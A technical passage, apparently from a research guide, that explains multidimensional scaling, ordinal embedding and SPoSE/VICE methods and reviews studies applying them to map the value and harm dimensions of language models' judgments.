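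Suppose a respondent rates the dissimilarity of three harms as 3 for A and B, 4 for B and C, and 7 for A and C. Since 3 + 4 = 7, the harms fit on a line, at 0, 3 and 7. If the rating for A and C is 5 instead, they no longer fit on a line, but they form a right-angled triangle in a plane. If that rating is 8, no map fits exactly, because the straight-line distance from A to C would be longer than the path through B.

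Classical scaling, which Warren Torgerson made workable in 1952, reaches these answers by arithmetic:

1. Square every dissimilarity in the table.
2. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Multiply the result by −½. This step is called double centring.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the new table. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the items' coordinates on one dimension.

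Double centring turns squared distances into products of positions, measured from the centre of the map. In the first example, the entry for A and C becomes −½(49 − 19.33 − 21.67 + 16.44), or −12.2. On the line, A is 3.33 below the average position and C is 3.67 above it, and −3.33 × 3.67 is also −12.2. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates on its dimension, so it measures how far the items spread out in that direction:

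| Distances | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | 24.7 | 0 | A line |
| 3, 4, 5 | 13.0 | 3.7 | A plane |
| 3, 4, 8 | 32.1 | −2.5 | None fits exactly |

Real ratings contain noise, so hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero. Researchers keep the dimensions with large eigenvalues and drop the rest.

### Using only the order

Classical scaling requires treating the ratings as actual distances, which is risky when respondents use number scales idiosyncratically. Roger Shepard and Joseph Kruskal at Bell Labs removed this requirement in the early 1960s. In *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, Kruskal (1964) assumed only that dissimilarities and distances are monotonically related, so that a more dissimilar pair should be further apart on the map.

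As Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, explains, Kruskal turned Shepard's idea into a problem of least squares. The program starts with some arrangement of the points and compares its distances, *d*, with the closest set of numbers, *d̂*, that has the right order. It then moves the points to reduce the mismatch and repeats. The usual measure of mismatch is

stress = √( Σ(*d̂* − *d*)² / Σ*d*² ).

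Without the denominator, the program could reduce the mismatch to zero by shrinking the whole map to a single point.

Suppose the judgments rank three pairs AB, BC, AC from most to least similar, but their distances on the current map are 3, 5 and 4. The last two distances are in the wrong order, and the closest numbers that don't violate the order are 3, 4.5 and 4.5. The stress is √(0.5/50), or 0.10. Moving the points can reduce it to zero.

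The non-metric method loses information by using only the order of the dissimilarities. The distances 3, 4 and 5 have the same order as 3, 4 and 7, so the method can place either set of three harms on a line, even though 3, 4 and 5 form a triangle. With four items, the order alone can require a plane. If the two largest dissimilarities are between pairs with no item in common, like the diagonals of a square, no arrangement on a line can reproduce the order. The order becomes much more restrictive as the list grows, since 100 items have 4,950 distances but only 200 coordinates in a plane.

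Kruskal called a stress of 0.20 poor, 0.10 fair and 0.05 good. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, warn against applying these labels mechanically, partly because stress rises with the number of items. They prefer to shuffle the data many times and see how often the shuffled data fit as well as the original. A map of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress had a stress of 0.184, close to "poor", but fitted significantly better than shuffled data (*p* < 0.001). A map of nine ratings of managers had a stress of 0.241 and did not fit significantly better than shuffled data (*p* = 0.29). Passing this test shows only that the judgments have some structure, so it is a minimum requirement for a map of values.

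### Replacing the table with triplets

A complete table requires a rating for every pair, and language models' ratings tend to heap on a few numbers. Ordinal embedding builds the map from comparisons instead. If a model says that harm A is more like N (the "near" item) than F (the "far" one), the map should satisfy

*d*(A,N) < *d*(A,F).

An odd-one-out answer supplies two such constraints. No map will satisfy every constraint if some answers are mistakes, so each method sets a penalty for answers that the map contradicts and looks for the map with the lowest total. Write *a* for the map distance to the item that the respondent called nearer, and *b* for the distance to the other. The last three columns show the penalty for one answer at different distances:

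| Method | Penalty | *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | *a* = 5, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised non-metric scaling | max(0, 1 + *a*² − *b*²) | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Crowd kernel, with μ = 1 | −ln[(μ + *b*²) / (2μ + *a*² + *b*²)] | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Stochastic triplet embedding (STE) | ln(1 + exp(*a*² − *b*²)) | 0.05 | 3.0 | 24 |
| Soft ordinal embedding | max(0, 1 + *a* − *b*) | 0 | 2 | 5 |

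Generalised non-metric scaling also penalises points far from the centre, which favours maps with few dimensions. The crowd kernel and STE are choice models, and their penalty for each answer is the negative log of its probability. STE is the logit model from earlier sections, with negative squared distance as the utility.

A widely used variant, t-STE, replaces exp(−*d*²) with (1 + *d*²/α)^(−(α+1)/2), where α is usually one less than the number of dimensions. This function falls more slowly with distance, so one badly wrong answer distorts the map less. In two dimensions, this choice gives α = 1, and the formula matches the crowd kernel's with μ = 1.

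Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, compared ten methods in about 500 experiments. They generated triplet answers from the distances in datasets with known coordinates, then checked how well each method recovered the original map. Soft ordinal embedding made the fewest errors on new triplets in all six of their general tests. One of the researchers, Ulrike von Luxburg, had co-invented it, but its lead was consistent. The paper prints the objectives of generalised non-metric scaling and the crowd kernel with the signs reversed.

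With moderate or high noise, however, soft ordinal embedding, STE, t-STE and a version of the crowd kernel that adjusts the coordinates directly performed about equally well. This result is probably more relevant to language models, given their position bias. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) recommends t-STE. A sensible precaution is to fit two of these methods and distrust any feature that appears in only one map.

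### How many comparisons

The number of triplets needed to map *n* items in *d* dimensions grows in proportion to *dn* log *n*. Roughly, this is because the map has *dn* coordinates, and finding an item's place among *n* others by repeated halving takes about log₂ *n* answers.

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, proved a version of this for noisy answers. With *m* random triplets, the fitted map's excess error in predicting new answers is at most roughly proportional to

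√(*dn* log *n* / *m*).

Halving this limit takes four times as many triplets. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (2017) argues that the limit does not depend on *d* if the points stay within a fixed distance of the centre, so the formula may give too high a limit for maps with many dimensions.

In Vankadara and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose sharply as the number of triplets increased from 0.5 to 1 times *dn* log *n*. With fewer triplets, no method beat a random map on most datasets. They recommend using twice *dn* log *n*. For 100 harms in three dimensions, that is about 2,800 triplets with natural logarithms or 4,000 with base 2, which is less than 1 per cent of the 485,100 possible questions. Asking each question in both orders doubles the larger figure to 8,000 calls, before any repeats.

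Position bias breaks the proof's assumption that errors are independent. Randomizing the order of the options makes a constant bias behave more like ordinary noise.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

More dimensions always allow a closer fit to the answers used to draw the map, because the map can then also fit mistakes in those answers. A better test is to hold out some triplets and check how many the map predicts correctly. Accuracy on the held-out triplets should rise until the map has enough dimensions, then level off or fall.

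Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann (2022), in *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli*, use a statistical test to choose the number of dimensions. They split the triplets into ten parts, fit a map to nine and use it to predict the tenth, and do this for each part in turn. They repeat this ten times on reshuffled data, which gives 100 accuracy figures for each number of dimensions. Then they test whether adding a second dimension improves accuracy, then a third, and so on, and stop at the first addition that brings no significant gain.

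The 100 figures come from overlapping data, so an ordinary *t* test would greatly underestimate the standard error. Künstle and colleagues apply a correction that makes the standard error about 3.5 times as large. They also use a stricter significance threshold because they run several tests.

In 81 simulations with known answers, the procedure found the right number of dimensions 73 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent when noise was low. Every error was an underestimate, so the result is best treated as a minimum. Underestimating suits a search for values because it is easy to invent an interpretation for a dimension that is really noise.

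In their human data, eight people compared textured surfaces that differed only in slant, but the procedure found a second or third dimension for five of them. Künstle and colleagues suggest that these five people used several visual cues, such as the size and density of the dots. A language model that compares descriptions of harms could similarly respond to their length or wording, so an additional dimension isn't necessarily moral.

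With language models, all versions of a triplet, including reordered and repeated ones, should be on the same side of the split between training and held-out data, so that the map isn't tested on answers it was fitted to. It also helps to measure how often the model gives the same answer when the options are reordered. If the answers match 95 per cent of the time but the best map predicts only 80 per cent of held-out answers (invented numbers), noise can't explain the gap, and a fixed map may be the wrong description.

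### Why the axes have no names

Rotating, flipping or shifting the whole map doesn't change the distances between its points. Triplet judgments also don't determine the map's overall size. The axes a program prints are therefore usually arbitrary.

Take model Q from the first section, whose judgments depended on harm and wrongfulness. Turning its map by 45 degrees gives two new axes, which measure the sum of the two attributes and the difference between them:

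| Item | Harm | Wrongfulness | (Harm + wrongfulness)/√2 | (Wrongfulness − harm)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory poisons a stream | 8 | 4 | 8.5 | −2.8 |
| A friend reads a private diary | 2 | 6 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| A tired driver dents a parked car | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | −1.4 |

The stream and the diary are 6.3 apart with either pair of axes. One researcher could report that the model distinguishes harm from wrongfulness, and another that it distinguishes how bad an act is from what kind of badness it has. No similarity judgment from Q could show which description is right. Naming an axis is therefore an interpretation that needs other evidence, such as separate ratings of harm that increase in that direction.

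Differences between respondents can fix the axes. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang's INDSCAL method, published in 1970, assumes that all respondents share one map but that each stretches or shrinks its dimensions. In a commentary for the Psychometric Society, Willem Heiser sets out the formula. For respondent *i*, the distance between items *j* and *k* is

*d*ᵢ(*j*,*k*) = √( Σ *w*ᵢₜ (*x*ⱼₜ − *x*ₖₜ)² ),

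where *x*ⱼₜ is item *j*'s position on dimension *t*, and *w*ᵢₜ is that dimension's salience for the respondent. Salience measures influence on judgments of similarity and not on preferences.

For example, four harms might sit at the corners of a square, combining low or high harm with low or high wrongfulness. If wrongfulness has four times the salience for a second model, the sides along that dimension double in length and the square becomes a rectangle. Stretching the square along a diagonal would have produced a diamond, so the rectangle shows that the axes run parallel to the square's sides.

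According to Heiser (2016), C. B. Horan had already proposed the model, but he averaged the respondents and so didn't solve the rotation problem. INDSCAL can't solve it either if every respondent has the same relative saliences. INDSCAL also assumes that respondents share their dimensions, which is a strong assumption for language models from different companies. The next section covers an approach that limits rotation by requiring coordinates to be mostly zero and never negative.

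### Tversky's objections

In 1977 Amos Tversky argued that similarity doesn't behave like distance. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

He also found that replacing one option can change which of the others people judge most similar to a given item. When people were asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, they most often chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often chose Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist, which made politics the obvious basis for grouping the first set, whereas having both Sweden and Norway in the second set made geography more obvious.

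Tversky proposed comparing features instead:

similarity of A to B = θ × (shared features) − α × (features of A alone) − β × (features of B alone).

Each bracket measures the importance of the features it contains. If α is larger than β, the first item's own features count more, so a little-known country will seem more similar to a familiar one than the familiar one seems to it.

Defenders of maps have responded by adding terms to the model. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed that judged dissimilarity depends on both distance and how crowded the map is around each item. Judgments become asymmetric if crowding counts more around one item than the other. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from a bias towards particular items, such as famous ones, rather than from similarity itself. To account for the Austrian example, the saliences in INDSCAL's formula could vary with the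 set of items as well as with the respondent. These additions let a map account for the effects, but a map with enough adjustable terms could fit almost any data, and one whose saliences change with every question is little help in finding stable dimensions.

Researchers can test how much this matters for language models. For asymmetry, they can ask about three harms, using each in turn as the reference. Suppose the model judges A to be more like B than like C, B more like C than like A, and C more like A than like B. No map can place the harms so that their distances match all three judgments, however many dimensions it has. As with preference cycles, coin flips would produce such a loop in 25 per cent of triples, so a map makes sense only if the model's rate is well below that.

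Odd-one-out questions avoid asymmetry because they have no reference item, but the model always judges how similar two items are with a third present. Researchers can check whether the map's errors on these questions are concentrated in triplets that contain particular items.

### Schwartz's circle

The best-known map of human values comes from Schwartz's questionnaires. In the current version, people rate how much they resemble the person in each of 57 descriptions, three for each of 19 values. Researchers then correlate the scores for each pair of values across people and turn the correlations into distances. One common formula is √(1 − *r*), which is 0 for a correlation of 1 and about 1.41 for a correlation of −1.

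The resulting map is roughly the circle described earlier. For example, self-direction is next to stimulation and opposite conformity. Later studies use data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups as a benchmark, and in those data the values appear in the order Schwartz's theory predicts.

This map of people's own priorities is based on differences between people. It shows which priorities go together, but not which rank highest. Someone who values power most and someone who values benevolence most both contribute to the same circle.

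### Value correlations in language models' answers

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same circle in six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. The basic prompt asked how much each description was "like you". Three others gave the model a name, a demographic profile or a short invented biography. The fifth, the Value Anchor, told it to answer as a person who emphasises one value, for example by "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution".

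The researchers drew a map for each prompt, then turned, flipped and shifted it to match the human map as closely as possible. These are the remaining differences for four of the models at a temperature of zero, where 0 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Basic prompt | Names | Value Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
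| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The Value Anchor maps reflect what the models have learned about how people's values relate. The prompt gives a person's priority, and the model predicts what else that person would care about. Rozen and colleagues found that scores were highest for the anchored value and fell towards the opposite side of the circle, roughly following a sine wave. This pattern is enough to produce the map. If scores follow a perfect sine wave and the anchors are evenly spaced, two values separated by an angle φ have a correlation of cos φ. The formula √(1 − *r*) then gives √2 × sin(φ/2), which is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle separated by that angle.

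The basic prompt comes closest to asking about the model's own priorities, and it gave the worst maps. Rozen and colleagues conclude that language models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities, but the maps alone don't support this. A model with perfectly firm priorities would give the same answers all 300 times, leaving no variation to correlate. If its answers varied slightly, the variation might be sampling noise, and there is no reason to expect noise to form a circle. Their observation that models sometimes answered questions about the same value differently is better evidence of incoherence.

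### A map from the wording alone

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, produced a similar map without asking a model any questions. They used a network to convert each of the 57 descriptions into a text embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then compared the embeddings.

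Schwartz's circle depends on opposites, but raw embeddings almost never give negative correlations because the descriptions share so much language ("It is important to him…"). Pellert and colleagues' method, SQuID, subtracts the average of the 57 embeddings from each one, which removes what the descriptions have in common. With the best of five embedding models, the correlations between the 19 values then accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the human correlations. After the resulting map was aligned with the human map, the similarities between their two axes were 0.88 and 0.82 (1 is perfect), which the researchers call fair.

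Subtracting the average embedding produces some of the opposition by itself. Suppose the descriptions formed four equally large groups with unrelated embeddings. After the subtraction, each group would have a correlation of −0.33 with every other. A negative correlation can therefore mean that two values are merely different, not that they conflict. But the subtraction doesn't explain why the most negative pairs tend to match the human ones, so the embeddings do contain information about how values relate. Some of that information may come from text about Schwartz's theory, since the questionnaire is freely available online.

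SQuID's map reflects a model's own priorities less directly than Rozen and colleagues' maps do. The network never chose or rated anything, so the map reflects how people write about values. It could help with choosing items, for instance by identifying descriptions that are too similar to be worth comparing.

Mapping the considerations that a language model itself uses would require similarity judgments from that model, given without a persona. Even then, the model might group items the way it predicts people would, or separate them by a distinction that doesn't affect its preferences. A later section explains how to regress the model's preferences on the map's coordinates, which can test for the second problem but not the first.

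## Finding nameable dimensions from odd-one-out choices

A map from ordinal embedding can be rotated freely, so its axes have no fixed meaning. Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE) removes most of that freedom by restricting the coordinates. Zheng, Baker and colleagues introduced it in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) to find out what people notice when they compare everyday objects. The same calculation works for any list of items, including harms.

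### How SPoSE works

SPoSE gives each item a list of coordinates, none of them negative. Each coordinate measures how strongly the item has some property, and zero means that it lacks the property. The similarity of two items is the dot product of their lists, which means multiplying the two coordinates on each dimension and adding up the results. For items *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that a respondent finds *i* and *j* most alike, and so picks *k* as the odd one out, is a softmax over the three similarities:

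P(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)].

Suppose there are two dimensions, injury and deception, and three actions with invented coordinates: punching someone (2, 0), secretly poisoning someone (1, 1) and lying (0, 2).

| Pair judged most alike | Dot product | Exponential | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punching and poisoning | 2 | 7.39 | Lying | 47% |
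| Poisoning and lying | 2 | 7.39 | Punching | 47% |
| Punching and lying | 0 | 1 | Poisoning | 6% |

Poisoning is rarely the odd one out because it shares injury with punching and deception with lying, which share nothing with each other.

In practice the researcher knows the choices and has to find the coordinates. SPoSE looks for the non-negative coordinates that maximise

Σ ln P(observed choice) − λ × (sum of all coordinates).

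The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes coordinates to zero unless they help predict choices. The researcher tries several values of λ and keeps the one that gives the best predictions on held-out triplets.

The penalty also removes surplus dimensions. Suppose two dimensions are duplicates, and an item has the value *a* on both. If we merge them into one dimension and multiply every value by √2, all the dot products stay the same, but the item's penalty falls from 2*a* to about 1.41*a*. A penalty on squared coordinates would be 2*a*² either way, so it would not favor merging them. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions for 1,854 objects, and 49 remained after they discarded those that had shrunk nearly to zero.

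### Why the axes are easier to name

Rotation does not change dot products or distances, so the requirement that coordinates be non-negative has to fix the axes. Rotating the three acts by 45 degrees moves punching to (1.4, 1.4), poisoning to (0, 1.4) and lying to (−1.4, 1.4), which breaks the requirement. Any other rotation also makes a coordinate negative, unless it just swaps the two axes.

This works because the list contains pure cases, an injury without deception and a deception without injury. If it contained only two mixed acts, at (2, 1) and (1, 2), the axes could turn a little without making any coordinate negative, and the penalty would determine their position. The original coordinates add up to 6. Turning the axes until the first act lies on one of them gives (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34), which add up to 5.37. The smaller sum has a lower penalty, so SPoSE would return the second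 solution, whose first axis blends injury and deception. A list of harms therefore needs, for each suspected property, some items that have that property and little else.

Sparsity also makes dimensions easier to name. If a dimension is zero for most items, a researcher can read the few items that score highest and ask what they share. On an ordinary map, every item has a position on every axis, so an axis's name has to fit the positions of all the items.

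### VICE and the stability of dimensions

SPoSE's penalty pulls large coordinates down as hard as small ones, and the researcher has to decide which leftover dimensions to discard. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, address both problems with a Bayesian version. VICE keeps SPoSE's choice formula but estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate. Its starting assumption about each coordinate *x* is a "spike and slab", a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero:

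*p*(*x*) = π N(0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) N(0, σ²_slab).

The narrow spike covers properties that an item effectively lacks, and the wide slab allows large values. For each dimension, VICE then counts the items whose coordinate is above zero with at least 95 per cent probability, and drops the dimension if there are five or fewer. With a list of 30 harms, this rule would drop a real consideration that applied to only four of them.

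Fitting starts from random numbers, so different runs can end with different dimensions. To check stability, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted each method 20 times to the same human answers and matched each dimension with its closest counterpart in the other runs. They counted a dimension as reproducible if the correlation exceeded 0.8.

| Items | Dimensions, VICE | Dimensions, SPoSE | Reproducible, VICE | Reproducible, SPoSE |
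|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 44 | 52 | 87% | 81% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 21 | 22 | 77% | 72% |
| 36 foods | 5 | 16 | 87% | 63% |

The methods differ most on the food set, which is the closest in size to a typical list of harms. SPoSE used 11 more dimensions than VICE on this set, but both predicted about 69 per cent of held-out choices. VICE also did much better than SPoSE when the researchers used only 5 or 10 per cent of the object data.

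Random restarts check whether the algorithm finds the same dimensions each time, but they can't reveal problems in the model's choices. If a language model groups harms by the length of their descriptions, length will reappear as a dimension in every run. A stricter test is whether the same dimensions appear when fitted to separate halves of the triplets and to separate wordings of the items.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also derive a sufficient number of random triplets. For *m* items and *d* dimensions, with the settings they suggest, it is

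50 × (*md* ln 5 + ln 1,000).

With this many triplets, the error rate on new triplets should be at most 10 percentage points above that on the fitted ones. For 100 harms, the formula gives about 41,000 triplets with five dimensions and 81,000 with ten. These figures are probably higher than necessary, since the formula gives 7.3 million for the 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions, and Zheng and colleagues came close to the best possible accuracy with 1.45 million.

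### What people notice about objects

The largest human dataset is in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023). It contains 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people about photographs of the same 1,854 objects. That is under half a per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. SPoSE found 66 dimensions, which cover kinds of thing, such as animals and food, and visual properties, such as colour.

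The dimensions predicted 64.1 per cent of held-out choices, where guessing would get 33.3. They could not have scored much above 68 per cent, because people disagree about many triplets and a model can at best predict the majority's choice. This limit, called the noise ceiling, was 86 per cent when the same person saw a triplet twice, although the repeats came so soon that some people may have remembered their answers. Much of the apparent noise was therefore disagreement between people, which pooled dimensions can't capture.

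There is also evidence that the names are meaningful. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the team's earlier study, describes a test in which people rated objects on a dimension after seeing only example images that scored high or low on it. Their ratings could predict how similar other people would find pairs of objects. Hebart and colleagues also found that objects people judged similar tended to produce similar patterns of activity in parts of the visual cortex, and that this relationship appeared within about a tenth of a second of people seeing the picture. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, mapped individual dimensions onto the brain and found them spread widely across it.

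The number of dimensions, 66, is less reliable. The first 1.46 million choices had given 49, and the larger dataset split some of these, for example by separating "green" from "plant-related", without improving overall accuracy. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reanalysed the same choices with another method and predicted 63.97 per cent of held-out choices with 35 dimensions, compared with 64.12 per cent for the 66. Because the count depends on the method and the amount of data, a finding that a language model has "12 moral dimensions" would mean little by itself.

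### The same test on language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models (*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). GPT-3.5 received a name and short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. The researchers fitted SPoSE to each model's choices and kept the top 66 dimensions to match the number of human dimensions.

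| Respondent | Held-out choices predicted | Noise ceiling | Share of possible gain over guessing | Dimensions that match a human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 74% | 31 of 66 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 74% | 42 of 66 |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 91% | – |

A match here means a correlation above 0.4. Du and colleagues divide accuracy by the ceiling and report 87 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for Gemini. This overstates the fit, because guessing alone would reach about half the ceiling. The fourth column subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing from both figures before dividing. By that measure, fixed coordinates miss about a quarter of what is predictable in each language model's choices, and under a tenth of what is predictable in people's.

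Du and colleagues could still give a single clear label to 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's. Both models shared broad dimensions with people, such as animals, food and technology, but split them more finely. For example, GPT-3.5 separated frozen treats from hot drinks. It had no dimensions for colour or shape. The researchers also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. In one analysis, GPT-3.5's dimensions matched the scans about 60 per cent as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent as well.

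These models are old, but they show that the method can turn a language model's choices into dimensions that people can name. Later work mostly uses the human dimensions as a target. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) judges models against them, and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses them to bring models closer to people. A study of a model's own values needs the method for finding dimensions, but it doesn't need the human dimensions as a target.

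### Good, bad and worse

Harms and goods differ from concrete objects in ways that could make the method fail. Most obviously, the respondent might base nearly every answer on whether the items are good or bad. In a list of 50 harms and 50 goods, 76 per cent of random triplets contain both. If the respondent always picks the lone good among two harms, or the lone harm among two goods, those triplets provide no information about anything else. A researcher who knew only which items were good could then predict 84 per cent of all choices, including correct guesses on the remaining triplets. High accuracy on a mixed list is therefore not evidence of finer moral dimensions.

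Human studies suggest that the danger is real. Shirai and Watanabe (2024), in *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, had 1,555 people rate about 390 short episodes. Ratings of the behaviour's morality correlated 0.96 with ratings of the episode's pleasantness, though mixing good and bad deeds in one list will raise that figure. The researchers had written five kinds of violation (harm, unfairness, disrespect for authority, betrayal and impurity), but a cluster analysis of people's answers found only two groups of violations; it found three groups of good deeds. In *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence*, people made odd-one-out choices among words for emotions, tastes and colours, and pleasantness linked emotions to tastes.

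But pleasantness doesn't always dominate. Of the 21 dimensions VICE found for adjectives, one seemed to represent negative words, while others concerned size, appearance and the senses. Fitting harms and goods separately is an easy precaution against pleasantness dominating.

Even among harms, severity can cause trouble, and SPoSE's formula makes it worse. If a slap, a punch and torture have injury coordinates of 1, 2 and 4, the dot products are 8 for punch and torture, 4 for slap and torture, and 2 for slap and punch. SPoSE therefore predicts that the slap will be the odd one out 98 per cent of the time, whereas most people would surely pick torture. A formula based on distance would also pick torture, because 2 is closer to 1 than to 4. SPoSE can fit the expected answer only by adding another dimension, such as "minor harms", which the slap and the punch share, and this would make one consideration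 look like two. Zheng and colleagues found that distances worked slightly worse than dot products for objects, but the comparison is worth repeating for harms.

### Wording, topic and policy

A language model encounters a harm only as a sentence, so it may group harms by their wording. This is less of a problem with objects, which look much the same however one describes them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on reworded moral scenarios. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally, perhaps because the descriptions differ by only a few letters. Newer models may do better, and the study asked for ratings, but surface wording can affect similarity judgments even more directly.

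The influence of topic is harder to remove. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people matched "cat" with "meow" while language models matched it with "rat". From a small number of cases, it suggests that models more often group by type. A model that grouped harms this way would pair two thefts even if their effects were very different. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) collected 9,880 odd-one-out choices from people, enough to cover every triplet of 40 words. The structure that people and models shared depended critically on whether a word was concrete or abstract, although the task did not ask about that distinction. Topic can dominate human answers as well. When *Beyond Choice* mapped people's feelings about moral and economic decisions, one of the two clear dimensions separated the moral scenarios from the economic ones.

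Language models have a further possible source of grouping, which people lack. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and their rules sort content into categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Consider three invented harms:

- A chemist deliberately poisons a reservoir.
- A student accidentally releases toxic gas in a laboratory.
- A soldier deliberately shells a village.

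A model that groups by policy category would pair the chemist with the student, because both cases involve dangerous chemicals, while one that groups by intent would pair the chemist with the soldier. There is no direct evidence that safety training has this effect on similarity judgments. The nearest observation is that Gemini refused some of Du and colleagues' object triplets because it classified the photographs as sensitive, and they had to substitute other images. Refusals would be more common with harms, and some harms would be refused more often than others.

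### No correct answer to check against

If a method groups a hammer with a lemon, we know something has gone wrong, but we have no such check for harms because people disagree about what moral similarity is. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected to earlier work on moral similarity, arguing that one person may judge it by catastrophic consequences and another by fairness, so averaging their answers combines different concepts under one label. Verheyen and Peterson responded to objections of this kind by collecting new data and analysing them with multidimensional scaling. *Representations of moral violations* found in three studies that people's ideas of what counts as a moral violation vary with their politics and how analytically they think.

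Questioning a single language model avoids the averaging, but the model may still use different concepts for different triplets. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites a finding that language models' conceptual structure changed with the task, while people's stayed consistent across cultures.

### What a direct study would look like

Nobody appears to have published a study that collects a language model's odd-one-out choices about moral acts, values or risks and fits dimensions to them. Riesenhuber thought in 2020 that the method could conceivably extend to abstract concepts, and the results with adjectives support this for people. Other researchers have used different methods to study the structure of morality. Landy and Bartels (2018), in *A Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, told people that someone had done one thing, asked how likely that person was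 to do another, and built a tree of moral violations from the answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) look for moral concepts in language models' internal activity.

A direct study could start with 100 harms of roughly similar seriousness, chosen using a preference scale, so that severity doesn't determine the choice in most triplets. Each suspected consideration should apply to at least 15 of the harms, including some where almost no other consideration applies, and should appear across topics and policy categories. The list might include both accidental and deliberate poisonings, and both frauds that cost the victim a day's wages and frauds that lead to a death. Including a reworded version of every item would show which dimensions depend on wording.

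The dimensions depend on the instruction as well as the items. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* asked people to judge triplets drawn from 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where they would expect to find the objects. A researcher studying harms could similarly ask for the odd one out with and without the earlier phrase "in what makes it bad". Dimensions that appear both ways are the best candidates for dimensions of the model's values. A dimension that appears only with the phrase may instead reflect the model's idea of what an ethicist would say.

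Forty thousand random triplets would be about enough for five dimensions by the cautious formula. Each would be asked once, with the order and labels shuffled. Another 1,000 triplets, asked four times in each of the six possible orders, would provide the test set and the noise ceiling. Running both sets under two instructions would take 128,000 calls, less than a third of the number used in the value-ladder study.

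There is no correct set of harm dimensions to check VICE's results against, but the researcher can test the method on a known attribute by telling the language model to judge only by how many people were hurt. VICE should then recover that attribute and little else from the model's answers. If it doesn't, failing to find a deception dimension in the main study would not show that the model ignores deception. The researcher can test for the influence of safety training by comparing an open-weight chat model with its base version, which has not had that training. A dimension that follows policy categories and appears only in the chat model would be good evidence of that influence. However, base models follow instructions poorly and would need worked examples, which might themselves suggest a way of grouping.

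Researchers should test each dimension's name separately. If the top items on a dimension all seem to involve deception, they can add a lie to harms that score near zero on it, changing as little else as possible. If the name is right, the model should pair the edited harms with other deceptions in new triplets. If it still pairs them with the same harms as before, the dimension needs another name.

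## Estimating how much each dimension weighs in the model's choices

A dimension found from odd-one-out choices may have no weight in a language model's preferences. Consider four invented harms that differ in severity and in whether they are digital or physical:

| Harm | Severity | Type | Badness for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glitch deletes a draft email | 1 | Digital | 1 |
| A cyclist scratches a garden gate | 1 | Physical | 1 |
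| Malware erases a clinic's records | 3 | Digital | 3 |
| A fire guts a clinic | 3 | Physical | 3 |

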